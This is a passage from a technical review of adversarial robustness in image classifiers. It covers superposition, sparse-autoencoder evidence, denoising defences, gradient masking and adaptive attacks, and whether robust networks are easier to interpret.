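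Accuracy under attack is a bigger problem for the idea that overlap between classes is the main cause. It stayed between 11% and 14% at every bottleneck width, even though the average overlap fell by four fifths. Among images that the network normally classified correctly, the attack caused errors on a slightly larger share with the widest bottleneck than with the narrowest. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a side effect of a less capable network, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with ordinary accuracy but accuracy under attack did not. Nearly removing superposition from the last layer also did not make the network robust, though superposition in earlier layers, or something else, could still be responsible.

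The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They note that an attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which need not be superposition in every network. The claim of sufficiency also needs qualifying, because some arrangements of overlapping directions are harmless, as the three-class example illustrates. The researchers' calculations show that two networks with the same number of classes and dimensions can require different attacks if their directions are at different angles. The amount of compression, which Gao and colleagues' theory emphasises, therefore does not by itself determine the attack.

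### Indirect measures in ResNet-18

The features in earlier layers are unknown, so researchers estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. The more features a layer packs into its dimensions, the harder it should be for an SAE of a fixed size to reconstruct the activations.

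Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the outputs of the four main stages of ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. One network had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with increasing budgets. With the same number of features allowed per image, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that adversarial training reduced superposition.

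They also counted how many SAE features were active on ordinary and adversarial images, using 100,000 images of each kind.

| Stage | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Second | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Third | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Fourth | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that an attack works by activating many features that interfere with the correct ones, and that the effects build up from stage to stage.

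Both measures are only proxies for the overlap between the network's own features. An SAE trained on natural images may need more features to describe any unusual activations, whether or not an attack caused them. The comparison also lacked images with random noise of the same strength, which would have helped separate the effect of an attack from that of any disturbance. The one-step attack barely changed the number of active features in the last stage. If it still fooled the network on many images, as such attacks usually do after ordinary training, then an error does not require a large rise in that number.

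Stevinson and colleagues ran a related experiment on a larger vision transformer. When they replaced its activations on adversarial images with an SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time, accuracy rose from 0% to only 1% or 2% at three of the four layers they tested and to 11% at the last. Most of what causes the error therefore survives in the features the SAE can represent. This makes it reasonable to look for an attack's effects in SAE features, but an error might survive reconstruction whatever its cause.

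Reconstruction error can also fall for reasons other than superposition, although Gorton and Lewis could not think of one. For example, two networks could each have two features at right angles, and so no superposition. Suppose the features account for 50% of the variation each in the first network, and for 90% and 10% in the second. An SAE limited to one feature at a time would leave up to 50% of the variation unexplained in the first network but only 10% in the second.

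There is some evidence that adversarial training has this effect, though it comes from a language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained copies of GPT-2 Small further, with and without attacks on the vectors that represent words. The SAE's error was 2.65% lower for the robust copy. Measured without an SAE, variation in the activations fell off more steeply from the most important directions to the least as adversarial training became stronger. Elimadi takes this as confirmation that robust activations are simpler, but the steeper fall-off could also explain the lower error without any reduction in superposition. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before training their SAEs, which removes differences in scale but not necessarily in how variation is spread across directions.

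### Robust networks with more features

The theory predicts that adversarial training should reduce superposition wherever it makes a network robust. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it often does the opposite. They trained an SAE on each layer and calculated what share pᵢ of the total activation each SAE feature accounts for. They then defined the number of effective features as

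F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer. On toy networks, the researchers could also calculate this measure directly from the weights, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.94.

The effect of adversarial training depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. The number of effective features as much as doubled on tasks with two classes but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but the deep layers gained up to four times as many. That gain disappeared when the researchers made the network a quarter as wide.

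Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding defensive features, while one without it has to drop features. This contradicts the claim that networks become robust by giving up superposition. It does not rule out interference as a cause, because F depends on how often and how strongly features are active, not on the angles between them. A robust network could store more features but arrange them to give an attacker less to exploit, much as the three-class example has overlapping directions but no adversarial examples.

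The two ResNet-18 studies found opposite results for the deep layers. They used different images and measured different things, and their results are compatible if a robust network uses more features whose activations are easier to reconstruct. SAEs may also be unreliable. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. Stevinson and colleagues did this for the classes in the last layer and found that accuracy under attack hardly changed, but the more important question is whether superposition among the unlabelled features in earlier layers affects robustness.

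## Removing adversarial noise from feature activations

If an attack works by disturbing a network's activations, removing the disturbance should restore the correct label. Attempting this is a way to build a defence and to test whether the disturbance can be separated from the information the network needs. Filters inside a network have usually raised robust accuracy by a few percentage points. Many larger gains disappeared once the attacker took the filter into account.

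### How the disturbance grows

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared a network's feature maps for photographs and their adversarial versions. In one example, a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 256 brightness levels made a ResNet-50 label a digital clock "space heater". A randomly chosen feature map from the middle of the network was active mainly in informative parts of the original photograph, but for the adversarial version it was also active across regions with nothing relevant in them.

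The budget limits the change to each pixel but not the change to the activations. Small changes can add up at every layer, as they do in a linear classifier. If each of 20 layers enlarged the disturbance by 15% relative to the other activations, the disturbance would end up about 16 times as large relative to them. False activations can then outweigh those the real object produces.

Xie and colleagues call this disturbance feature noise, although it is not random. They acknowledge that it is easy to see but hard to measure. Adding a filter to a network and retraining it changes the size and spread of all its activations, so a disturbance of 0.5 in one network is not comparable to 0.5 in another. Their direct evidence is therefore a set of pictures. These do not include images with random noise of the same strength for comparison.

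### A filter inside the network

Xie and colleagues added filters, which they call denoising blocks, between the layers of a network. At each position i in a layer's output there is a list of activations xᵢ, with one number per channel. A block processes these lists in three steps:

1. It computes a weighted sum over all positions in the image, giving more weight to positions with similar activations:

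   yᵢ = (1/C(x)) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ.

Here f measures how similar two positions are, and C(x) scales the result. This is non-local means, which people already used to clean up noisy photographs. A 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels at each position, with the same learned weights W everywhere. Finally, a residual connection adds the result to the original activations, so the output is xᵢ + Wyᵢ.

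In the simplest version, f is the dot product of xᵢ and xⱼ, and C is the number of positions. In the Gaussian version, which did slightly better, f is exp(θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ) / √d), where θ and φ are learned linear transformations and d is the number of channels. C is then the sum of the weights, so yᵢ is a true weighted average.

The simple version can be worked out by hand for four positions and two channels, one for "clock" and one for "heater". Positions 1 and 2 show a clock and have activations (2, 0). Positions 3 and 4 show a blank wall and have activations (0, 0). An attack then adds a false heater activation at position 3, changing its activations to (0, 0.6).

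For position 1, the dot products with the four positions are 4, 4, 0 and 0, so

y₁ = [4 × (2, 0) + 4 × (2, 0)] / 4 = (4, 0).

Position 3 resembles only itself, with a dot product of 0.36, so

y₃ = 0.36 × (0, 0.6) / 4 = (0, 0.054).

The false activation was 30% as strong as the clock's and is now only 1.4% as strong. But the filter would weaken the activation from a real heater just as much if the heater were visible only at position 3. The other two steps limit this loss. If W leaves y unchanged, the block's output is (6, 0) at position 1 and (0, 0.654) at position 3, so the lone activation is 11% as strong as the clock's. Training can adjust W to change this ratio.

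The filter works in this example because the disturbance is rare. If the attack instead added 0.6 to the heater channel at all four positions, y₁ would be about (4.36, 1.42), and the heater activation would be 32% as strong as the clock's, slightly more than before the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for such disturbances.

### How much the filter contributes

Xie and colleagues added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152 and trained the whole network adversarially on ImageNet, using PGD attacks computed through the blocks as well. The table gives accuracy under white-box PGD with perturbations of up to 16/256.

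| Network | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method (a different network) | 27.9% | – | – |
| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | 52.5% | – | 39.2% |
| The same with four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| The same, blocks without the 1×1 convolution | 52.1% | 36.8% | – |

Accuracy under the 10-step attack rose from 27.9% with the earlier method to 55.7%, but the denoising blocks added only 3.2 of those 27.8 points. The other 24.6 came from using a different network and a large adversarial training run on 128 graphics processors. Under the 2,000-step attack, the blocks added 3.4 points. The earlier method was also a doubtful baseline, because other researchers had disputed its robustness.

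Some of that improvement could come from having more layers. As a control, the researchers tested blocks with the 1×1 convolution and residual connection but no filter. In the white-box tests, these did worse than blocks with any of the filters, even a plain average over neighbouring positions. The researchers also tested the networks against five black-box attacks with a budget of 32, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The network without blocks scored 43.1%, the one with filterless blocks 44.1% and the one with non-local filters 46.4%. Networks with filters that covered only neighbouring positions scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, so those filters added little or nothing in this test.

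Filtering alone did not help. Without the 1×1 convolution, the network scored 52.1% at 10 steps, slightly less than the network with no blocks. Training failed without the residual connection.

In normally trained networks, the blocks changed accuracy on clean images by less than 0.2 points, about as much as repeating the training did. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because feature noise appears only under attack. But in adversarially trained networks, the blocks raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 65.3%. The share of clean accuracy that these networks kept under attack rose from 84% to 85% for the 10-step attack and from 63% to 65% for the 2,000-step attack. More than half of the gain under attack therefore matches a general improvement in accuracy. The blocks may make adversarial training work better overall, as well as removing noise from attacked images.

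All the white-box attacks targeted a wrong class chosen at random from the thousand in ImageNet. Making a network give a particular wrong label, such as "zebra" for a clock, is usually harder than making it give the nearest wrong label, so these scores are higher than they would be under an untargeted attack.

### Denoisers that work on the image

A denoiser can also clean the picture before it reaches the classifier, so the classifier itself doesn't have to change. But a denoiser trained to match the original pixels leaves a faint residue, which the classifier's layers then amplify. In 2018, Liao and colleagues addressed this with the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD). They trained it to make the cleaned picture produce nearly the same activations late in the classifier as the original picture. Their method had won the defence track of a 2017 competition.

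Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, concentrated on the activations that matter most for the predicted class. They multiplied each feature map fₖ in the last convolutional layer by the weight wₖ that the predicted class gives it:

φₖ = wₖ fₖ.

Each feature map is multiplied by a weight, so a disturbance of 0.5 counts as 1.0 in a map with a weight of 2 but as 0.05 in a map with a weight of 0.1. During training, an attack changes each picture to move the weighted maps as far as possible, and the program adjusts the denoiser to bring them back. A second network helps make the cleaned pictures look natural. A similar denoiser trained to match pixels instead gave much less protection.

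On CIFAR-10, the denoiser did very well against an attacker who computed the perturbations for the classifier alone, as if there were no denoiser. The classifier's error rate with the denoiser in place was 8.9% on clean images and 12.8% on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. With HGD, the error rate on such examples was 46.9%.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Some defences resist PGD only because they deprive it of useful gradients, a fault known as gradient masking. The three-pixel classifier from the first section can illustrate it. It labels the image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) "cat" because

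m = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ − 2 = 0.30

is positive. Suppose that a defender tries to remove noise by rounding every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a pixel no longer changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The classifier now seems robust. Yet with a budget of 0.06, an attacker can submit (0.44, 0.26, 0.74), which rounds to (0.4, 0.3, 0.7). This gives m = −0.6 and the label "dog". Without rounding, m would have been −0.24, so the defence has made the error worse.

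An attacker can get around the rounding by applying it when computing the classifier's output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. PGD then moves the pixels in the right directions and finds the image above. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works on many defences that contain a step with no usable gradient.

A defence can also fail without masking any gradients. Liao's and Zhou's denoisers are ordinary neural networks, so an attacker with copies of the denoiser and the classifier can compute exact gradients through both together. Zhou and colleagues tested their denoiser and Liao's, called HGD, against attackers with increasing access. The table shows error rates under PGD.

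| What the attacker uses | Zhou and colleagues' denoiser | HGD |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier only | 12.8% | 46.9% |
| The classifier and a similar denoiser | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| The actual denoiser, with approximate gradients (BPDA, 20 steps) | 51.3% | 85.0% |
| The actual denoiser, with exact gradients | 95.2% | 98.1% |

The first row is for CIFAR-10, and its HGD was trained differently from the others. The study does not name the dataset for the other rows. Neither difference could plausibly explain a rise from 12.8% to 95.2%. The third row also shows that an adaptive attack can be too weak. BPDA is meant for steps without usable gradients, and a study that used only BPDA here would have reported that nearly half the images withstood the attack.

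Xie and colleagues' denoising blocks passed a harder test, because PGD computed its gradients through the blocks during both training and evaluation. Accuracy was also levelling off between 1,000 and 2,000 attack steps, so running the same attack for longer would have lowered it only slightly.

Several kinds of denoising defence later failed. Some compressed an image, smoothed it or rebuilt it from small pieces of other images, and attackers with full access defeated them by approximating the gradients. HGD had won its competition, but Xie and colleagues found that it classified only 0.04% of images correctly when it had to withstand all five of the competition's strongest attacks. Filtering activations does not guarantee robustness either. One method, k-WTA, kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the others to zero. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving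 Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* that later tests traced its apparent robustness to gradient masking.

To make such mistakes less likely, many researchers now use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop for each image. They also invite adaptive attacks on the listed networks, because a defence could be tuned to resist AutoAttack specifically.

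### Modules that rescale activations

Recent modules for filtering activations mostly produce small gains under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues compared eight add-on methods, including their own, on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 44.3% without any of them and between 43.4% and 47.3% with one added. Two of the methods made it less robust.

Their own module, A3, learns which channels to scale down and by how much. During training it also produces a version of the activations with the same channels scaled up, and the training penalises the network if the scaled-down version does worse. A3 raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20 steps of PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Accuracy under the two attacks differed by 4.8 points for the original network and 11.4 with A3, so much of the gain under PGD probably came from PGD working less well. The 3.0-point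 gain is close to what Xie and colleagues gained from their blocks, although the networks and images were different.

### Sparse projections

A simple linear filter has no hidden gradients and allows exact guarantees. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, reduced each image to between 100 and 200 numbers before classifying it. They compared principal component analysis (PCA), in which each number is a weighted sum of all the pixels, with a sparse version that uses about 5% of the pixels for each number. Both methods filter pixels rather than hidden activations.

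If the classifier after the projection is linear and there are two classes, no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than

m(x) / ‖Wᵀu‖₁

can change the label. Here m(x) is how far the score is from the boundary, W is the projection, u contains the classifier's weights, and ‖Wᵀu‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights that the pixels end up with. Take a digit with 784 pixels and a weight vector of length 1. If all the weights are equal, they add up to 28, and a margin of 1 guarantees safety up to a change of 0.036 per pixel. If only 39 pixels have weight, the sum is about 6.2 and the guarantee extends to 0.16. This is the linear explanation of adversarial examples in reverse, since an attacker with fewer pixels to use has fewer small changes to add up.

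The example exaggerates the benefit because a classifier that combines 100 components, each based on 39 pixels, can still depend on every pixel in the image. Using fewer pixels may also reduce the margin.

In the experiments, a small nonlinear network followed the projection, so the exact guarantee did not apply. Under a one-step attack on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, accuracy was below 80% with ordinary PCA and above 95% with the sparse version. The sparse version also did slightly better under an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. The only other task was telling airplanes from frogs in small greyscale pictures, and both tasks are much easier than ImageNet.

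### Repairs at test time

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for large models, so some recent defences leave the model's weights unchanged and act only when the model processes an image. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes one such method, which works on the activations and requires no training.

Much of this work concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) observes that adversarial images can be "falsely stable", meaning that slight random noise moves their activations unusually little. When the defence detects this, it uses the attack method PGD to change the image so that its activations move away from where the attacker put them. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead uses a small denoising network, trained on images with random noise. The network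 is trained to restore the pixels and to keep the image's activations pointing in their original direction, which resembles Liao and colleagues' approach.

It is not always clear which part of a test-time defence provides the protection. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) examined two methods that adjust CLIP's text input for each image and average its predictions over several altered copies of the image. The two methods scored 61.1% and 61.9% on adversarial images, while averaging alone scored 61.6%. An attacker can optimise a perturbation to work on average over such copies, much as the designers of the stop-sign stickers did for different viewpoints.

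Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a more selective method because they may identify particular features to suppress. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing 495 of 49,152 SAE features made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks, which place a misleading written word on an object. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points. Written words are an easier target than adversarial perturbations, though, because the model reads them correctly and may have distinct features for them. Stevinson and colleagues' reconstruction experiment showed that just passing activations through an SAE does not remove adversarial noise from them.

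Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, applied the idea to models that control robots from camera images. The attack was a printed-looking patch inserted into the camera image at intervals to disrupt the robot's actions. The researchers trained an SAE on activations from normal runs and found a feature that was active mostly when the patch was present. They also trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect the patch from the activations. When the probe detects it, the defence changes the activations h to

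h − λzd,

where z is how active the feature is, d is its direction and λ is the strength of the correction. With λ = 1, this removes the feature's whole contribution.

In simulation, one model completed 54.4% of its tasks without a patch and 26.0% when the patch appeared ten times per run. The defence raised the completion rate with the patch to 32.4%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so chance could shift it by about four points. The other three gains, measured with fewer patches or on a second model, were 1.0 to 2.4 points and could easily be due to chance.

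The feature's direction evidently carries information that the robot needs, as one would expect if features share directions. When the researchers suppressed the feature all the time, the success rate without a patch fell from 54.4% to 35.2%. Even when they applied the correction only while the patch was present, a λ of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best and stronger corrections did worse. The patches were designed to disrupt the robot, not to escape the probe, and an adaptive attacker could add the probe's output to the quantity the patch has to minimise. Horiba and colleagues leave tests with unfamiliar attacks to later work.

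### The best current robust accuracy

The highest scores in *RobustBench* belong to adversarially trained networks without denoising blocks. The table compares them with the best entries for MeanSparse, a method that filters a network's activations after training.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best MeanSparse entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
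| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% | 58.9% |

The network that leads on CIFAR-10 is the one whose attacked images Bartoldson and colleagues showed to human raters. It still scores about 17 points below their estimate for people. The ImageNet score is not comparable with Xie and colleagues' 55.7%, because their attack had a perturbation budget four times as large but aimed at a random class.

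Whether a denoising method ranks first on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.3% accuracy for MeanSparse under AutoAttack, which would put it first. Croce and colleagues, who aim to report the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has achieved, list the same network at 73.1%. They do not explain the difference, but the method's design suggests a reason. MeanSparse replaces activations close to their average with the average itself. Small changes within that range do not affect the output, so the gradient there is zero, as in the rounding example. All six MeanSparse entries in Croce and colleagues' list score slightly below the corresponding networks without the filter.

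The weighted average in Xie and colleagues' blocks is nevertheless common in current networks, for other reasons. Its Gaussian version is mathematically equivalent to self-attention, the main operation in transformers, and Swin-L is a transformer that applies self-attention within parts of an image. Self-attention does not seem to be what makes Swin-L robust, because when one research group trained both Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network without self-attention, Swin-L scored 59.6% and ConvNeXt-L scored 58.5%.

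Larger networks and more training images have made a bigger difference. On CIFAR-10, another group used images from a generative model for adversarial training and reached 67.3% with one network and 70.7% with a much larger one. Progress on the list has slowed since, and Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entry from after 2024. Robustness also still reduces accuracy on clean images. The robust networks that Bunzel compared with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

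## Whether robust networks are easier to interpret

Adversarial training somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images, but it may make networks easier to interpret as well as more resistant to attacks, and several research groups have concluded that robust networks are more interpretable. People recognise pictures made with these networks more easily, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct their activations more accurately. However, most of the groups' evidence consists of pictures that look better, and few studies have tested whether people understand the networks better.

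### Input gradients that follow the object

Attackers use the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss or a class's score with respect to the pixels. When displayed as an image, it shows where small changes would affect that loss or score most, so researchers also use it as a kind of explanation, called a saliency map.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared these gradient images for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other recognisable parts of the object, while the ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise. The researchers only rescaled the gradients and clipped extreme values, so the difference did not come from image processing. They compared the images by eye and called the experiments exploratory.

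A simplified task from the same paper suggests where the noise comes from. Each input has one strong value, which is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak values, which are only slightly correlated with the class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each averaging +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak value by 0.06 makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time and withstands any change smaller than 1.

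The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights. The accurate classifier has small weights on 10,000 values and zero weight on the strong one, while the robust classifier has all its weight on the strong value. If the strong value represented something visible, such as an outline, only the robust classifier's gradient would show it.

Following the gradient much further makes the contrast even clearer. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD on large photographs with an ℓ2 budget of 40, compared with 1 during training. The resulting images for robust networks often looked like members of another class, while those for ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the original. Researchers call the robust networks' gradients perceptually aligned. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found the same effect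 with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over noisy copies of the image, so the effect does not depend on training against PGD.

### Rebuilding an image from its activations

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at the activations that feed into the last layer, which they call the representation, R(x). They started from one image, x₁, and searched for the change δ that brings its representation closest to that of an unrelated image, x₂:

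minimise ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖ over δ.

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the resulting image had nearly the same representation as x₂ but still looked like x₁. With a robust ResNet-50, it looked like x₂, whichever image the search started from. This also worked for target images from classes the network had never seen in training.

Engstrom and colleagues mainly measured how closely the search could match the target when δ had a limited ℓ2 size. Small changes brought the ordinary network's representation close to the target. The robust network's did not come close until the limit was far larger than the one used in training, so its stability extends well beyond the perturbations it was trained to resist. This measures how much an image has to change, but not whether the change makes sense to a person, which they judged by eye. The metamer experiments used almost the same procedure but tested people,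 and their results also favoured adversarially trained networks.

Engstrom and colleagues also visualised single units by changing an image to make one unit's activation as large as possible. In an ordinary network, this mostly produces patterns that mean nothing to a person. Earlier researchers got clearer patterns by shifting and rotating the image during the search, or by allowing only natural-looking results, but these techniques are themselves responsible for part of what looks meaningful. The robust network produced meaningful patterns without them. For a given unit, different starting images led to the same kind of pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

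### Robustness to changes that leave the manifold

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain the clearer gradients in terms of the manifold of natural images, which the dimpled manifold model also assumes. A gradient that points along the manifold describes a change from one natural-looking image to another, while one that points off it describes a change that looks like noise.

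To measure this, they add random noise u to an image and separate out the part that leads off the manifold, u_off. They then compare the two effects on the network's output f:

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²].

A low ratio means that the network is relatively insensitive to changes that leave the manifold. When the noise is very small, a change u alters the output by about g · u, where g is the gradient. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, with standard deviation σ, the denominator is σ²‖g‖² and the numerator is σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. The ratio is therefore

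‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

For an image with two values and a manifold that runs along the first, a gradient of (3, 4) gives a ratio of 4²/(3² + 4²), or 64%. If training reduces the gradient's second component to 1, the ratio falls to 1²/(3² + 1²), or 10%, and the gradient points mostly along the manifold.

This theorem nearly states one property in two ways, and explaining why robust training would produce that property is harder. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold, because the classes differ there, but responding to changes that lead off the manifold doesn't help it classify the training images. A penalty on sensitivity in all directions therefore removes off-manifold sensitivity first. They acknowledge they have not proved this for neural networks.

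Their experiments support the argument. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to increasing levels of robustness and used an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. The least robust networks responded more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise of the same size, as expected under the dimpled manifold model. As robustness increased, the response to off-manifold noise fell while the response to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. At still higher levels of robustness, the networks also stopped responding to on-manifold changes, and their accuracy fell steeply.

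The researchers compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, which estimate how to change a noisy image to make it more probable as a natural picture. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell, so more robustness is not always better for interpretation. The researchers measured similarity using the activations of AlexNet, which match human judgements of similarity fairly well, but no people rated the gradients.

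### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robustness produces aligned gradients, aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks on unaltered images only, with an extra term in the loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇ₓfₜ(x), g(x, t))].

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, fₜ is the score for class t, and g(x, t) is a direction that should make image x look more like that class. The cosine compares the directions of the two gradients but not their lengths, and λ sets the weight given to their alignment.

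No one knows the correct directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest is the direction from the current image towards one arbitrary training picture for each class. Another is the direction towards the average picture of the class. The most elaborate substitute uses directions from a diffusion model. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

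| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack, ℓ2 0.5 | Attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

The networks became substantially robust without being trained on any attacks. Increasing λ made the gradients look more meaningful and raised robustness further. Adding the same term to an existing form of adversarial training raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 from 43.5% to 45.8%.

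Controlling a network's gradients can evidently make it robust, but it is less clear whether the gradients need to be meaningful to people. The difference between a truck and one arbitrary photograph of a frog poorly describes what makes something a frog, yet aligning gradients to such differences raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 0% to 46.6%. These differences consist largely of broad areas of colour, so the training may work mainly by steering gradients away from fine detail. Aligning gradients to smooth directions unrelated to any class would help show whether the robustness comes from this smoothness or from the gradients' meaning.

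### What people can predict about a unit

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted in 2020 that claims about robust networks matching human vision were "mostly based on visualizations". A picture can look meaningful without helping anyone work out what the network will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives a stricter measure of an explanation's usefulness:

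P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a similar test on nine networks, including an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. They picked 84 units at random from each network. In every trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that had the opposite effect, then decided which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. Thirty people judged each unit.

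When the 18 examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, roughly 30 points better than guessing. The researchers found no practically relevant difference between the networks. When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, people did significantly better with the robust ResNet-50 than with the ordinary one. They also did better with the robust ResNet-50 than with every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet.

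Robustness therefore made synthetic images more useful for studying units, but it did not noticeably make the units easier to understand. The improvement makes sense, since generating an image to maximise a unit's activation in an ordinary network tends to produce adversarial patterns. But even for the robust network, photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images, and researchers can collect photographs for an ordinary network too.

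The researchers planned the experiment to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller advantage. They also tested only single units. If networks store features as directions across many units, a robust network might have clearer features without having clearer units.

A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the new photographs were ones that drew extreme responses from each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on the ordinary ResNet-50 and another non-robust network, using slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of responses. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. The researchers did not run this harder test on the robust network, though doing so might have shown whether its cleaner images give people a more general understanding.

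### Radiologists' ratings

A doctor using an image classifier is more interested in where it found signs of disease than in single units. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) asked six radiologists to rate gradient maps for 100 images of each of three kinds, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the correct disease).

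Some of the robust networks used dual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales activations according to their usual range, and the dual version keeps separate settings for clean and adversarial images.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

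The radiologists rated the ordinary networks' maps almost useless and the best maps about halfway up the scale. For knee MRI, adversarial training alone made little difference.

These expert ratings of real medical images are better evidence than a few selected pictures, but they still measure how closely a map matches what a radiologist expects to see. If a network correctly reported a tumour but relied partly on a mark left by the scanner, a map that highlighted only the tumour would get a high rating and hide the problem. Testing whether the maps help radiologists understand the network would require asking them to predict its answers or identify its mistakes.

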